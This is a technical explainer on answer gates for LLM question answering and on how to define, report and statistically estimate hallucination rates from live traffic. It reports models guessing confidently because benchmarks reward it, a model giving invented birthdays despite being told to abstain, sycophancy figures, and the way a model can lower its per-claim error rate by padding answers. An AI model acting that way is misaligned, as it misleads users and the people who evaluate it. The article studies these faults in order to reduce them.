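# Reducing hallucinations in deployed question-answering systems by withholding and deferring answers

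## What an answer gate does and what it can prevent

Most current systems that answer questions in ordinary language use a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to predict which words come next. These models write fluently even when what they write is false, and such false statements are called hallucinations. An answer gate reduces the number of hallucinations that reach users by scoring each draft answer at run time and releasing it only if the score passes a threshold. Otherwise, the system either abstains (it displays a notice instead of an answer) or defers (it passes the question to a person or another system).

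In the small-claims case *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered the airline to pay C$812.02 to a passenger who had relied on its website chatbot's advice that travellers could claim a bereavement fare after flying. The chatbot's answer linked to a policy page that ruled this out. The tribunal held Air Canada responsible for all the information on its website, including the chatbot's answers, and found that it had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate.

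### The path of one question

In a constructed example, an employee asks her company's assistant how many days a year she may work from abroad. The assistant first searches the company's documents. Typically, software converts the question and every stored passage into lists of numbers, ranks the passages by how close their numbers are to the question's, and passes the top few to the language model along with the question. This arrangement is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The model then drafts the answer "Employees may work from abroad for up to 20 days a year."

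Without an answer gate, the assistant's draft goes straight to the employee's screen. A gate adds a component that scores the draft first, for instance by how well the retrieved passages support it. If the score is 0.62 and the threshold is 0.70, the employee sees a notice that the assistant has no reliable answer, or the system forwards her question to the personnel department.

Real systems have more steps. *A corrective agentic hybrid RAG and an operations-grounded evaluation* (2026) describes an assistant for a scientific facility that merges the results of several searches, reorders them with a second model that reads each passage together with the question, and writes an answer with citations. The assistant then quickly critiques its draft and rewrites it once if it fails. A separate score combines the relevance of the evidence, how well the evidence supports the draft, the draft's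 completeness, and the number of names in it that the system cannot verify against a structured database of known entities. If the score falls below 0.4, the assistant searches again, more intensively.

*Locating Answer-Correctness Signals in Frozen Large Language Models* (2026) applies the score even earlier. The model first answers without retrieving any documents, and a probe (a classifier that scores the finished answer) estimates whether the answer is right. The researchers fit a curve that converts the probe's raw output into a probability, so the threshold is a minimum probability of being right. If the answer meets the threshold, the system returns it without searching. Otherwise, the system retrieves passages, answers again and scores the new answer, up to a fixed number of rounds.

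Both designs resemble an answer gate, but when the rounds run out, each returns the best draft it has, however poor. The threshold determines how much more work the system does, but the user always gets an answer, even when the documents don't contain one. To turn either design into an answer gate, a designer has to make the system withhold the best draft if it is still below the threshold at the end.

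*When Confidence Takes the Wrong Path* (2026) describes a much stricter rule. It accepts an answer as low-risk only when three checks agree: the model's uncertainty about the answer is low, the evidence does not contradict it, and the retrieved material connects to it. The few answers that pass are right far more often than the average draft, but coverage, the share of all questions for which the system releases an answer, is low. Part of the loss comes from the third check, which links names in the answer to a graph of entities and so cannot assess yes-or-no answers or numbers. The rule would reject "20 days" whether or not it was right, and the company would need another way to handle every question of that kind.

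### Two meanings of hallucination

Writers use "hallucination" for two different faults. In OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), it means a confident answer that is not true. Elsewhere it means a statement that lacks groundedness, which is to say that the supplied sources do not support it, whether or not it is true. Many definitions combine the two. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, for example, counts unsupported, incorrect and internally inconsistent content as hallucination.

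The difference matters as soon as a source is wrong. Suppose the employee's company raised the limit from 20 to 30 days in January and nobody removed the old page from the search index. Four things can then happen:

| Page retrieved | Draft answer | True? | Supported by the page? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New page | 30 days | Yes | Yes |
| Old page | 20 days | No | Yes |
| Old page | 30 days | Yes | No |
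| Old page | 45 days | No | No |

A gate that scores groundedness perfectly releases the second draft and withholds the third. There is a case for withholding the third, since neither the employee nor anyone auditing the system can trace its figure to a document. But withholding it doesn't prevent a false answer. The second draft is false, and it reaches the employee with a citation that probably makes her more inclined to believe it.

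In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) define hallucinations as plausible falsehoods. They note that their result also covers the other definition, statements the sources don't support, because they assume that the training data contain no errors and so can't support a false statement. That is a fair assumption for a proof about the minimum number of errors a model will make, but few companies could make it about their own document store. A team that announces a lower hallucination rate therefore has to state whether it counted false answers or unsupported ones.

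### Answer gates and release gates

"Evaluation gating" and "quality gate" also refer to a release gate, a test suite that a new model, prompt or search index must pass before going live. A release gate tests versions of a system and does not process users' questions.

*AGO AI Quality Gate* (Zeloni, Lo Conte and colleagues, 2026) describes a quality gate that an Italian consulting firm runs for its clients. Consultants assemble test questions from past conversations and run them on the system. Each test case is rated promote, manual review, block or not evaluable, and a single blocked case blocks the new version. A statistical check then compares the new version with the one already in use. It estimates the probability that the new version's pass rate is more than three percentage points lower. If that probability is 0.8 or more, the check blocks the new version, and if it is at least 0.5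 but below 0.8, the check sends the version to a human reviewer.

Neither kind of gate replaces the other. In simulations where the candidate was worse, Zeloni and colleagues found that their statistical gate still promoted it in 22.2% to 35.1% of cases, compared with 29.3% to 41.8% for a naive comparison. Even a version that deserves promotion will get some questions wrong, so an answer gate is still needed. The consulting firm's test suite checks whether the system drew on the expected version of each document, and a mismatch blocks the release. One test question about working abroad would have exposed the stale page before any employee saw it, whereas a groundedness score at run time would have passed answers based on that page every time.

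*CARGO* (2026) uses "gate" in a third sense. Its "retrieval gate" compares each live question with a stock of questions that have reference answers. If the match is close enough (0.80 on its default scale), a language model, called the judge, grades the live answer. Otherwise the answer goes ungraded. This gate controls measurement and does not affect what the user reads. From here on, "gate" without a qualifier means an answer gate.

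### Why models answer when they should not

An answer gate is useful mainly because models don't always decline to answer when they lack the facts. Kalai and colleagues offer a two-part explanation for this.

The first part concerns pretraining, the stage at which a model learns to reproduce the patterns of a large body of text. Some facts, such as people's birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can learn them only from text that states them. The paper proves a lower bound on the error rate for such facts. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, one should expect the model to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after pretraining, even when the text contains no mistakes.

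That would do little harm if later training taught the model to admit ignorance. The second part of the argument is that developers tune their models to do well on benchmarks, most of which give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If the model has probability *p* of being right, answering scores *p* points on average and abstaining scores zero, so guessing is better whenever *p* is above zero. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that the paper surveys grade this way.

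The proposed remedy is to state a confidence target *t* in the instructions and to deduct *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. The average score for answering becomes

*p* − (1 − *p*) · *t*/(1 − *t*),

which is above zero exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. With *t* at 0.9 a wrong answer costs nine points, and only a model more than 90% sure gains by answering. With *t* at 0.75 it costs three. (Kalai and colleagues print two for this case, apparently a slip, since their formula gives three.)

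An answer gate applies the same rule from outside the model. If the gate's score is the true probability that a draft is correct, a threshold of 0.9 releases exactly the drafts worth submitting under the nine-point penalty. The operator does not have to wait for benchmark designers to change their scoring or for developers to retrain their models in response.

Simple arithmetic shows that guessing maximises the score under right-or-wrong grading. The 2025 paper's further claim, that this grading is what keeps models guessing, is an inference from how popular benchmarks award points, and the paper does not test it by training one model under two scoring rules. Georgia Tech's *Evaluating Large Language Models for Accuracy Incentivizes Hallucinations* announces a later article of that title, by the same authors, in the journal *Nature*.

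OpenAI illustrated the incentive with two of its own models on SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions. The models are now outdated, but the pattern in their results is unusually clear.

| Outcome on SimpleQA | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No answer given | 52% | 1% |
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |

Ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini first, but per hundred questions the newer model made 49 fewer errors and gave only two fewer correct answers. Because these are different models, the comparison does not show what a gate on o4-mini would have achieved. Despite its caution, the newer model still got more than half of its answers wrong, 26 of the 48 it gave per hundred questions.

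Telling a model to answer only if it knows, or giving it access to documents, does not reliably prevent hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for the first author's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates. This is an anecdote about one model from 2025, but it shows that the instruction does not guarantee that a model will withhold a wrong answer. Their paper also cites several studies in which access to documents reduced hallucinations, but retrieval does not remove the incentive to guess when a search finds nothing useful.

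### A gate adds no knowledge

An answer gate receives a draft answer and either releases or withholds it. It cannot correct a draft, for example by changing a wrong "20 days" to the right "30 days", so the number of right answers that reach users can only stay the same or fall, whatever score and threshold the gate uses. A gate can withhold wrong answers, but it also withholds some right ones because no score separates the two perfectly. The errors most worth preventing are confident errors, which are wrong answers delivered without any sign of doubt, because users have no cue to check them.

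A system can easily eliminate errors by withholding enough answers. Kalai and colleagues describe one that uses a fixed list of questions with known answers and a calculator, and responds "I don't know" to everything else. It never hallucinates, but it is of little use to anyone with other questions. Every real gate falls between that system and one that releases every answer, and its value depends on how many wrong answers it blocks for each correct one it withholds.

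*Trust Mechanisms for Offline Generative AI at the Edge* (2026) illustrates the trade-off between rejecting unanswerable questions and losing answerable ones. It tested a simple gate on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer, using 100 questions of each of three types. The gate uses only the similarity between the question and the best retrieved passage, so it acts before an answer is drafted. On average, it let through 91% of the questions that the documents could answer. It rejected 88% of questions on subjects that the documents did not cover, but only 28% of questions on a covered subject whose answer was missing.

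The similarity scores explain the gap. They averaged 0.60 for answerable questions and 0.44 for questions on subjects the documents don't cover, a difference that a threshold can use to separate them. For questions on a covered subject with no answer in the documents, the average was 0.56. If the employee asks whether the 20 days include public holidays, and no document says, the search will still find a page about working from abroad that closely matches her question. The model then has relevant text that doesn't contain the answer. A gate based on similarity will let most such questions through, and catching them requires a score that examines the draft itself.

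Any increase in correct answers has to come from elsewhere in the system. A second search may find the current page, or a colleague in the personnel department may know about the change in January. The gate helps by identifying the questions that warrant this extra effort.

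## Choosing which hallucination rate to report

A team that installs an answer gate usually wants to report how far the hallucination rate has fallen, but that rate can be defined in several ways. For one gate and one set of questions, the team can accurately report a fall of 65%, 70% or 83%, depending on what it counts as an error and what it divides the errors by. The published rates below all cover false statements, not unsupported ones.

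### Claims, answers and conversations

Most answers longer than a sentence contain several claims that someone could check separately. If an answer makes ten claims and each independently has a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The model's hallucination rate is then 5% per claim and about 40% per answer. Real errors tend to cluster, because a model that misreads a question gets several claims wrong at once, so the true rate per answer is usually lower than this calculation suggests.

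When it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI published rates of both kinds for ChatGPT's production traffic (conversations with real users), with web browsing available. The models are now outdated, but the chart shows how much the unit matters:

| Model | Wrong claims | Responses with a major wrong claim | Right claims per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
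| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |

From o3 to gpt-5-thinking, the share of wrong claims fell by 65% and the share of responses with a major error fell by 78%. The choice of measure also changes how models rank. GPT-4o had a slightly higher share of wrong claims than o3 but a lower share of responses with a major error. This is probably in part because o3 made more claims per response, which gave it more chances to make an error. The figures imply about 8.8 claims per response for o3 and 7.8 for GPT-4o.

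The two error columns also differ in severity because the second counts only major errors. If o3's errors were independent, about 70% of its responses would contain at least one error, but only 22% contain a major error. Some of that gap exists because errors cluster in the same responses, and the rest because the second column excludes minor errors. The chart doesn't show how much each contributes.

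Length matters even more in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), which reports the model's safety tests. On conversations that users had flagged for factual errors, GPT-5.5's individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct than GPT-5.4's, but its responses contained an error only 3% less often. OpenAI explains that the newer model makes more claims per response. For example, if an old model made 10 claims per response and 10% were wrong, and a new one made 13 and 7.7% were wrong, the share of wrong claims would fall by 23%, but both models would average about one wrong claim per response.

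A model can also lower its rate per claim without fixing any errors, by adding trivially true claims. If one of an answer's four claims is wrong, the rate is 25%, and adding six such claims lowers it to 10%. A model can lower its rate per answer by saying less, so the last column of OpenAI's chart is useful. It shows that gpt-5-main, which has lower error rates than o3 on both measures, also gives fewer correct claims per response.

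OpenAI's system card *GPT-5.6* (6 August 2026) counts any factual error in both rates and takes its prompts from three difficult sets: prompts representing fact-heavy ChatGPT conversations, conversations that users had flagged, and hard medical, legal and financial questions. A language model with web access grades the responses, and it makes some mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol cut error rates by roughly 60% on all three sets compared with GPT-5.5 Instant, which it replaced. The smaller GPT-5.6 Luna cut them by over 60% on the medical, legal and financial questions but by only about 30% on the other two sets.

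OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) changed the measures again. It reports whether a response contains any error and whether it repeats the specific error that a user had flagged. The second measure probably makes new models look slightly better than they are, because the flagged errors came from older models. In little more than a year, OpenAI's published figures moved from production traffic to selected prompts and from major errors to any error. Difficult prompts give researchers a more sensitive signal, but nobody can multiply the improvements in these cards together to get a long-run trend, and OpenAI warns that the newer rates do not describe ordinary use of ChatGPT.

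A rate with no stated unit is harder still to interpret. OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, includes a table that gives Astra 4.2% and GPT-5.6 Sol 12.2% on an "internal hallucination benchmark", without a unit or denominator. The post also states that Astra was three times less likely than Sol to misrepresent its own capabilities in one evaluation. Since 12.2 is about three times 4.2, the benchmark may well measure claims the model makes about itself rather than about the world, though the post does not confirm that these are the same test.

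Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* that the benchmark figures also changed on launch day, to 2% and 9.4%, and had returned to their original values by the following evening. The original figures imply a reduction of 66%, and the launch-day figures imply 79%. An OpenAI spokesperson told her that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points from run to run. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, pointed out that the system card does not give the number of test items. Without that number, readers cannot tell whether the change is noise, because the difference between 4.2% and 2% is about two answers in a test of 100 items and 220 in a test of 10,000.

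An answer gate releases or withholds each answer whole, so the answer is the natural unit for reporting its hallucination rate. For a chat service, the rate per conversation is also useful. If 3.5% of answers are wrong and the errors are independent, a conversation of five answers has about a 16% chance of containing at least one wrong answer.

The team also has to decide before grading starts which errors are major. One workable rule is to call an error major if a user who believed it could be harmed by acting on it. A wrong limit on days abroad could put an employee in breach of tax or visa rules, while the wrong name for a form would waste a few minutes of her time. Sorting by topic, as OpenAI does with its high-stakes set, is easier but cruder, because an answer about tax law can contain a trivial mistake.

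### One gate, three rates

Suppose the company's assistant drafts answers to 1,000 questions, and 900 of the drafts are right and 100 wrong. The gate withholds 70 of the wrong drafts, but also 72 of the right ones:

| | Right drafts | Wrong drafts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released | 828 | 30 | 858 |
| Withheld | 72 | 70 | 142 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

Users now see 30 wrong answers instead of 100. The team can divide those 30 by all the questions, by the released answers, or by the 172 questions that did not get a right answer (30 answered wrongly and 142 withheld).

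| Rate | Without the gate | With the gate | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors per question | 100/1,000 = 10% | 30/1,000 = 3.0% | 70% |
| Errors per released answer | 100/1,000 = 10% | 30/858 = 3.5% | 65% |
| Wrong answers as a share of everything not answered correctly | 100/100 = 100% | 30/172 = 17.4% | 83% |

Three numbers determine all of these rates. The error rate without the gate, *e*, is 0.10. The catch rate, *s*, is the share of wrong drafts that the gate withholds, here 70 out of 100, or 0.70. The false-block rate, *f*, is the share of right drafts that it withholds, here 72 out of 900, or 0.08. The gate misses a share 1 − *s* of the wrong drafts, so

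errors per question = *e*(1 − *s*) = 0.10 × 0.30 = 0.030.

Subtracting both kinds of withheld draft from 1 gives the coverage:

coverage = 1 − *es* − (1 − *e*)*f* = 1 − 0.070 − 0.072 = 0.858.

Dividing the first result by the second gives the errors per released answer, 0.030/0.858, or about 0.035. For the third rate, the share of questions that get a correct released answer is (1 − *e*)(1 − *f*) = 0.828. The other 0.172 of questions don't get one, and dividing 0.030 by 0.172 gives 0.174.

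A team can lower errors per question simply by withholding more drafts, because the formula for that rate does not include the false-block rate. A gate that withheld 70% of all drafts at random would also bring errors per question down to 3.0%, but users would get about 270 right answers instead of 828. Errors per released answer would stay at 10%. That rate drops below *e* only if *s* is greater than *f*, meaning that the gate withholds a larger share of the wrong drafts than of the right ones. Errors per released answer is therefore the better sign that the score separates wrong drafts from right ones, but it should be reported with coverage, since withholding nearly every answer can also bring it to zero.

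*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) gives a real example where errors per question hide an improvement. The researchers had Qwen3-14B, an open model, draft answers to 2,000 trivia questions without access to documents, and compared two gates on the same drafts. One gate used the model's own estimate of whether its answer was true. The other used a version of the model that the researchers had trained on 8,000 graded answers to recognise correct ones. Across two thresholds, the first gate had an average coverage of 20.2%, with errors in 23.0% of released answers. The second had an average coverage of 30.9%, with errors in 14.5% of released answers.

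Multiplying coverage by errors per released answer gives errors per question, which are nearly the same for the two gates, at 4.6% and 4.5%. For every 1,000 questions, the first gate released 46 wrong answers and 156 right ones, while the second released 45 wrong answers and 264 right ones. Automatic grading by exact match can mark a valid answer wrong, but a partial human check did not change the finding.

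The choice of rate also matters for models without a gate. In OpenAI's SimpleQA counts, gpt-5-thinking-mini is wrong on 54% of the questions it answers and 33% of the questions it does not answer correctly. For o4-mini, the rate among questions not answered correctly is 99%, which is higher than its rate among questions answered.

### Benchmarks that divide differently

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, uses the third denominator in its benchmark of factual knowledge, which Jackson, Keating and colleagues introduced in *AA-Omniscience* (2025). They describe the hallucination rate as the proportion of wrong guesses when the model does not know the answer. The formula in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* is

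incorrect / (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted).

On 1 November 2026, the lowest hallucination rates were 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 14% for Command A+. The chance that a user's question gets a false answer also depends on how many questions the model answers correctly, so none of these rates measures it.

Artificial Analysis also publishes accuracy and a Net Score. The Net Score runs from −100 to 100, with zero meaning as many wrong answers as right ones, so it appears to be the percentage right minus the percentage wrong. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%, and a Net Score of 46, so it must be wrong on about 22% of the questions, which is roughly 70% of the 32% it does not get right. A reader who saw only the 70% hallucination rate would be unlikely to guess that this model is the most accurate on the list. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination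 rate but is not among the top three on Net Score, where third place is 46. By the same arithmetic, it would be getting fewer than half of the questions right.

When the benchmark launched in November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) found that all but three models were more likely to answer a difficult question incorrectly than correctly. Those scores are not comparable with the current ones, because version 1.1 dropped questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' Net Scores.

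The AA-Omniscience rate has a serious defect as a measure of a gate, because every right answer the gate withholds increases the denominator and lowers the rate. Suppose the gate in the example withheld 270 right drafts instead of 72 and caught no more wrong ones. The rate would improve from 17.4% to 8.1%, although users would lose another 198 right answers. Errors per released answer would correctly rise, from 3.5% to 4.5%.

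The Net Score does count lost right answers against the gate. Without the gate, the assistant would score 80.0 (900 right minus 100 wrong, per thousand). With it, the assistant scores 79.8, because the gate stops 70 wrong answers but also 72 right ones. The gate is therefore worth having only if a wrong answer does more harm than a right answer does good.

In *PHANTOMBENCH*, Jung and Gonen (2026) ask models about things that do not exist. They invented more than 60,000 terms and names, such as "entermolecule chemistry", by recombining parts of real ones, and discarded any that appeared in a huge collection of web pages, books and papers. Any information a model gives about these terms is made up, so they define the hallucination rate as the share of all questions on which the model does not abstain.

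Among six small open models, the rate ranged from 7.3% for Llama 3.1 8B to 73.3% for Gemma 3. The rate also depended on the wording of the question. Across the models, it was 16.2% for questions about whether the thing existed and 33.4% for questions about what it meant, which presuppose that it exists.

With questions about invented concepts, *e* is 1 if the model always attempts an answer, so errors per question reduce to 1 − *s*. Errors per released answer would be 100% for any gate that released anything, and there are no right drafts from which to estimate *f*. A system that refuses every question scores 0%, which matters in practice because Jung and Gonen found that models that abstained more on invented concepts also tended to abstain more on real ones. Some of the counted hallucinations may be charitable readings of a garbled name, because human raters judged the invented names of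 events, works and places less specific than real ones. The method is still an easy way to test how a gate handles questions that have no answer, provided the team also tests it on questions that do.

### The minimum to report

For a gated system, three counts are enough to calculate all three rates: 828 right answers released, 30 wrong answers released and 142 questions without an answer. The last group includes questions that the model declines to answer in its own draft and questions that go to a colleague, though any mistake the colleague makes still counts against the service as a whole.

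The count of wrong answers should distinguish major errors from minor ones, because a gate may catch them at different rates. Suppose 20 of the 100 wrong drafts contained a major error and the gate stopped 10 of those. Total errors would fall by 70%, but major errors would fall by only 50%. The published counts would be 828 right, 20 wrong with a minor error, 10 wrong with a major error, and 142 withheld.

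The team cannot recover the original 10% error rate from these counts alone. It also has to keep and grade the withheld drafts. Here, 70 of them were wrong and 72 were right, which lets the team calculate the catch rate and the false-block rate. Without those grades, an outsider cannot tell whether the gate stopped 70 errors or the assistant made few errors to begin with.

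## Estimating the rate from live traffic

Unlike in the example of 1,000 questions, nobody in live use knows which answers are wrong, and checking every answer by hand would take about as long as answering the questions by hand. A team instead estimates the hallucination rate from a sample. A hallucination here means a false answer, whether or not the retrieved documents support it. People grade a few hundred answers, a judge may grade many thousands more, and the team uses the human grades to correct the judge's. The assistant in the example has no gate yet and gets 10% of its answers wrong, but the team doesn't know this rate.

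### Why complaints and test sets cannot give the rate

Many services already collect complaints and thumbs-down votes, which are useful for learning what kinds of error occur, but not how often. Suppose a service gives 100 wrong answers and 900 right ones. Users vote down 6 of the wrong answers, and also 18 of the right ones because they were slow or unwelcome. The thumbs-down rate is 2.4%, although the error rate is 10%, and three quarters of the votes fall on right answers. Confident errors in particular draw few complaints. The passenger in *Moffatt* had no reason to complain about the chatbot until Air Canada refused his claim. Votes can also fall while the error rate stays the same, for instance because a new model writes more persuasively.

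A fixed test set suits a release gate, but it contains only the questions somebody thought to include. Kulkarni, Bhatawdekar and Garcia (2025), in *A practical blueprint for evaluating conversational AI at scale*, describe how Dropbox tests Dash, its workplace assistant. The company continuously samples and scores live traffic as well as running fixed suites. Among the low-scoring live answers, its engineers found failures that synthetic test questions had often missed, including rare file formats that the search handled badly and vague questions that set off hallucinations. (Low-scoring answers are a good place to look for faults, but like complaints they can't supply a rate.)

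OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports results from both a fixed set of prompts and live traffic for sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. On the fixed set, gpt-5-main's score was 64% lower than GPT-4o's. In a random sample of live responses, sycophancy fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users. The fixed-set result matched the live results in direction and rough size, but it could not have shown the difference between the two groups. A fixed set would be less reliable for estimating how often a problem occurs, because developers often fill such sets with hard cases, as OpenAI did for its later hallucination tests.

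### Drawing the sample

The team first logs every question with its draft answer (released or withheld), the retrieved passages and the date. It then picks a period, say one month, and draws a random sample of answers to grade.

A simple random sample contains few questions from any small, high-risk category. Suppose 10% of the assistant's questions concern tax, visas or dismissal, and the assistant gets 19% of those wrong but only 9% of the rest. A simple random sample of 400 would include about 40 high-risk questions, and the estimate of their error rate would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points either way. If the team stratifies the sample, drawing 200 questions at random from each group, that margin falls to about 5 points.

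The team then has to undo the imbalance. It would find about 38 wrong answers in the high-risk group and 18 in the other, or 56 out of 400, which is 14%. Weighting each group by its share of traffic gives the right figure:

0.10 × 19% + 0.90 × 9% = 10%.

Stratifying this way widens the margin of error on the overall rate from 2.9 points to 3.6, so a team that only wants the overall rate should sample the groups in proportion to their traffic. Answers from the same conversation also tend to be wrong together, so a team that samples whole conversations has to calculate the margin with the conversation, not the answer, as the unit.

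### Rubric, labels and agreement

Before grading starts, the rubric should define how to grade an answer that is right but omits an exception, which errors count as major, and whether "I could not find this" counts as an answer. It also needs a category for answers that a labeller cannot verify, because forcing labellers to guess adds noise to the labels.

Labellers need to check each answer against the sources that were authoritative on the day the user asked. Checking only the retrieved passages would measure groundedness, so the "20 days" from the stale page would be marked correct. Labellers should record truth and groundedness separately, and they should not see the judge's verdict, because it could influence them.

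At least two people should grade the same answers independently. Suppose each of two labellers marks 20 of 200 answers as wrong, and 14 of those are the same answers. They agree on 188 of the 200, or 94%. That sounds high, but two people who each marked a random tenth of the answers would agree 82% of the time. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the possible agreement beyond chance the labellers achieve:

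kappa = (0.94 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.67.

A low kappa usually means that the rubric is vague or that labellers lack the sources they need, and the team should fix that before grading more answers. It should also decide in advance how to settle any remaining disagreements, such as by getting a third opinion.

Shopify's *Building Production Ready Agentic Systems* reports how well an LLM judge agreed with human labels on conversations with Sidekick, the company's assistant for merchants. At least three product experts label sampled conversations on several criteria, and the team treats the agreement among people as the most a judge could achieve. The judge's first version had a kappa of 0.02 with the human labels, barely better than chance. Repeated changes to its prompt raised this to 0.61, compared with 0.69 between people. The criteria cover general conversation quality, so the judge may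 do better or worse on factual errors alone. Shopify also does not state whether it measured the 0.61 on conversations not used to tune the prompt. If it used the same ones, the figure is probably too high.

Human labels can also be wrong. OpenAI's judge for GPT-5 had web access, and people who independently checked the claims it extracted agreed with it on 75% of them. When OpenAI inspected the disagreements, the judge tended to be right about errors that the people had missed. This supports the judge, but it also means labellers without enough time or search access can be a poor standard. OpenAI does not break down the remaining 25% by type of mistake, an omission that matters a great deal when the model under test gets only 4.5% of its claims wrong.

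### Correcting the judge's count

Suppose the team's judge flags 80% of wrong answers (its sensitivity) and leaves 95% of right answers unflagged (its specificity). If 100 of 1,000 answers are wrong, it flags 80 of those and 45 of the 900 right ones, so the estimated rate of wrong answers is 12.5% when the true rate is 10%. The judge overstates the rate by a quarter even though its kappa with the truth is about 0.68, similar to the kappa between Shopify's judge and people.

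The flagged answers are a mixture of true and false alarms. If *r* is the true rate,

flagged rate = *r* × sensitivity + (1 − *r*) × (1 − specificity).

Collecting the terms in *r* gives

flagged rate = *r* × (sensitivity + specificity − 1) + (1 − specificity),

and therefore

*r* = (flagged rate + specificity − 1)/(sensitivity + specificity − 1).

For the team's judge, the formula gives (0.125 + 0.95 − 1)/(0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.075/0.75 = 0.10, which is the true rate. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies it to language models that grade answers.

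"Positive" means "hallucinated" here. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) also defines a positive as an incorrect response, but Lee and colleagues and Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, use "positive" to mean "correct". Under their definition, the team's judge has a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.80, and the same formula gives the accuracy, 90%. Swapping the two values in their version gives an accuracy of 110%, but with a different judge the same mistake might produce a believable number.

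The team's judge overstates the true rate when it is below 20% and understates it when it is above 20%. The overstatement becomes severe when errors are rare, because nearly all the answers are right and even a small false-alarm rate produces many flags. At a true rate of 3%, the judge would flag 24 wrong answers and 48 or 49 right ones per thousand, giving an estimated rate of 7.25%.

Lee and colleagues simulated a worse judge, which accepted 30% of wrong answers and rejected 10% of right ones. They ran the simulation 10,000 times at each of 21 levels of true accuracy. Each run had 1,000 answers that only the judge graded and 200 with human labels, 100 right and 100 wrong. Intervals based on the judge's uncorrected count almost never contained the true accuracy, except near the level where the judge's two kinds of mistake cancel out. The corrected 95% intervals contained it close to 95%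 of the time. They account for sampling error both in the answers the judge graded and in the 200 labels used to estimate its sensitivity and specificity.

### Prediction-powered inference

Another method, prediction-powered inference (PPI), measures the judge's average error instead of its sensitivity and specificity. The team runs the judge on the answers that people have labelled, subtracts the human rate from the judge's rate, and then subtracts that difference from the judge's rate on the large sample.

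Suppose people find errors in 20 of 200 labelled answers (10%), and the judge flags 25 of those 200 (12.5%), so it overestimates the error rate by 2.5 points. If it flags 13% of the large sample, the PPI estimate is 13 − 2.5 = 10.5%. The Rogan–Gladen formula gives 0.08/0.75, or 10.7%.

A refinement called PPI++ decides how much weight the judge deserves:

estimate = human rate + λ × (judge's rate on the large sample − judge's rate on the labelled sample).

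Setting λ to 1 gives ordinary PPI, and setting it to 0 ignores the judge. For the team's judge, a λ of about 0.62 minimises the variance when the large sample is very large, and the estimate is then 10.3%.

The three methods differ much more in precision than in these estimates. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, derive variance formulas for all of them. Applied to the team's judge, with a true rate of 10%, 200 human labels and an unlimited supply of judge grades, they give these margins for a 95% interval:

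| Method | Margin (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±4.2 |
| Rogan–Gladen correction | ±4.5 |
| PPI | ±3.5 |
| PPI++ | ±3.0 |

The team would get a slightly better estimate by averaging its 200 human labels without the judge than by using the Rogan–Gladen correction, which divides by 0.75 and so magnifies every sampling error in the numerator. With PPI++, using the judge narrows the interval to about what 370 human labels alone would give.

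Chen and colleagues prove that ordinary PPI has lower variance than Rogan–Gladen in large samples whenever the judge is imperfect but better than chance, provided the labelled answers are a random sample of the same traffic. They also simulated sets of 2,000 answers, of which people had labelled about 20, 100 or 200, using judges that were right 60% to 80% of the time. All the corrections removed most of the judge's bias, but Rogan–Gladen estimates were still considerably biased with only 20 labels. PPI++ intervals were typically 35% to 55% narrower than ordinary PPI intervals. With a judge that was right 60% of the time on both kinds of answer, Rogan–Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as PPI++ intervals.

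The same ranking appeared on real data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers. Chen and colleagues estimated how often Claude Opus 4 beat each of three rivals, using 41 to 49 human votes per pair and a judge for the rest. The 90% intervals were on average 27 to 30 points wide with PPI++, 35 to 44 with ordinary PPI, and 76 to 96 with Rogan–Gladen, which is wide enough to give almost no information. A good fact-checking judge should lose less precision, because the judges here were weak and picking the better of two answers depends more on taste than checking a company's leave policy does.

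### When the correction breaks

The denominator, sensitivity + specificity − 1, is called Youden's *J* and measures how much better than chance the judge is. The team's judge has a *J* of 0.75. Suppose it actually flags 6% of right answers but the team believes it flags 5%. The corrected rate is then 11.2% instead of 10%. With a judge that catches only 35% of wrong answers, *J* is 0.30 and the same one-point mistake produces an estimate of 13%. At a *J* of zero, the judge's flags contain no information about whether answers are right, and the formula divides by zero. Fiedler points out that PPI++ degrades more gradually. As the judge gets worse, λ shrinks towards zero and the estimate relies more on the human labels.

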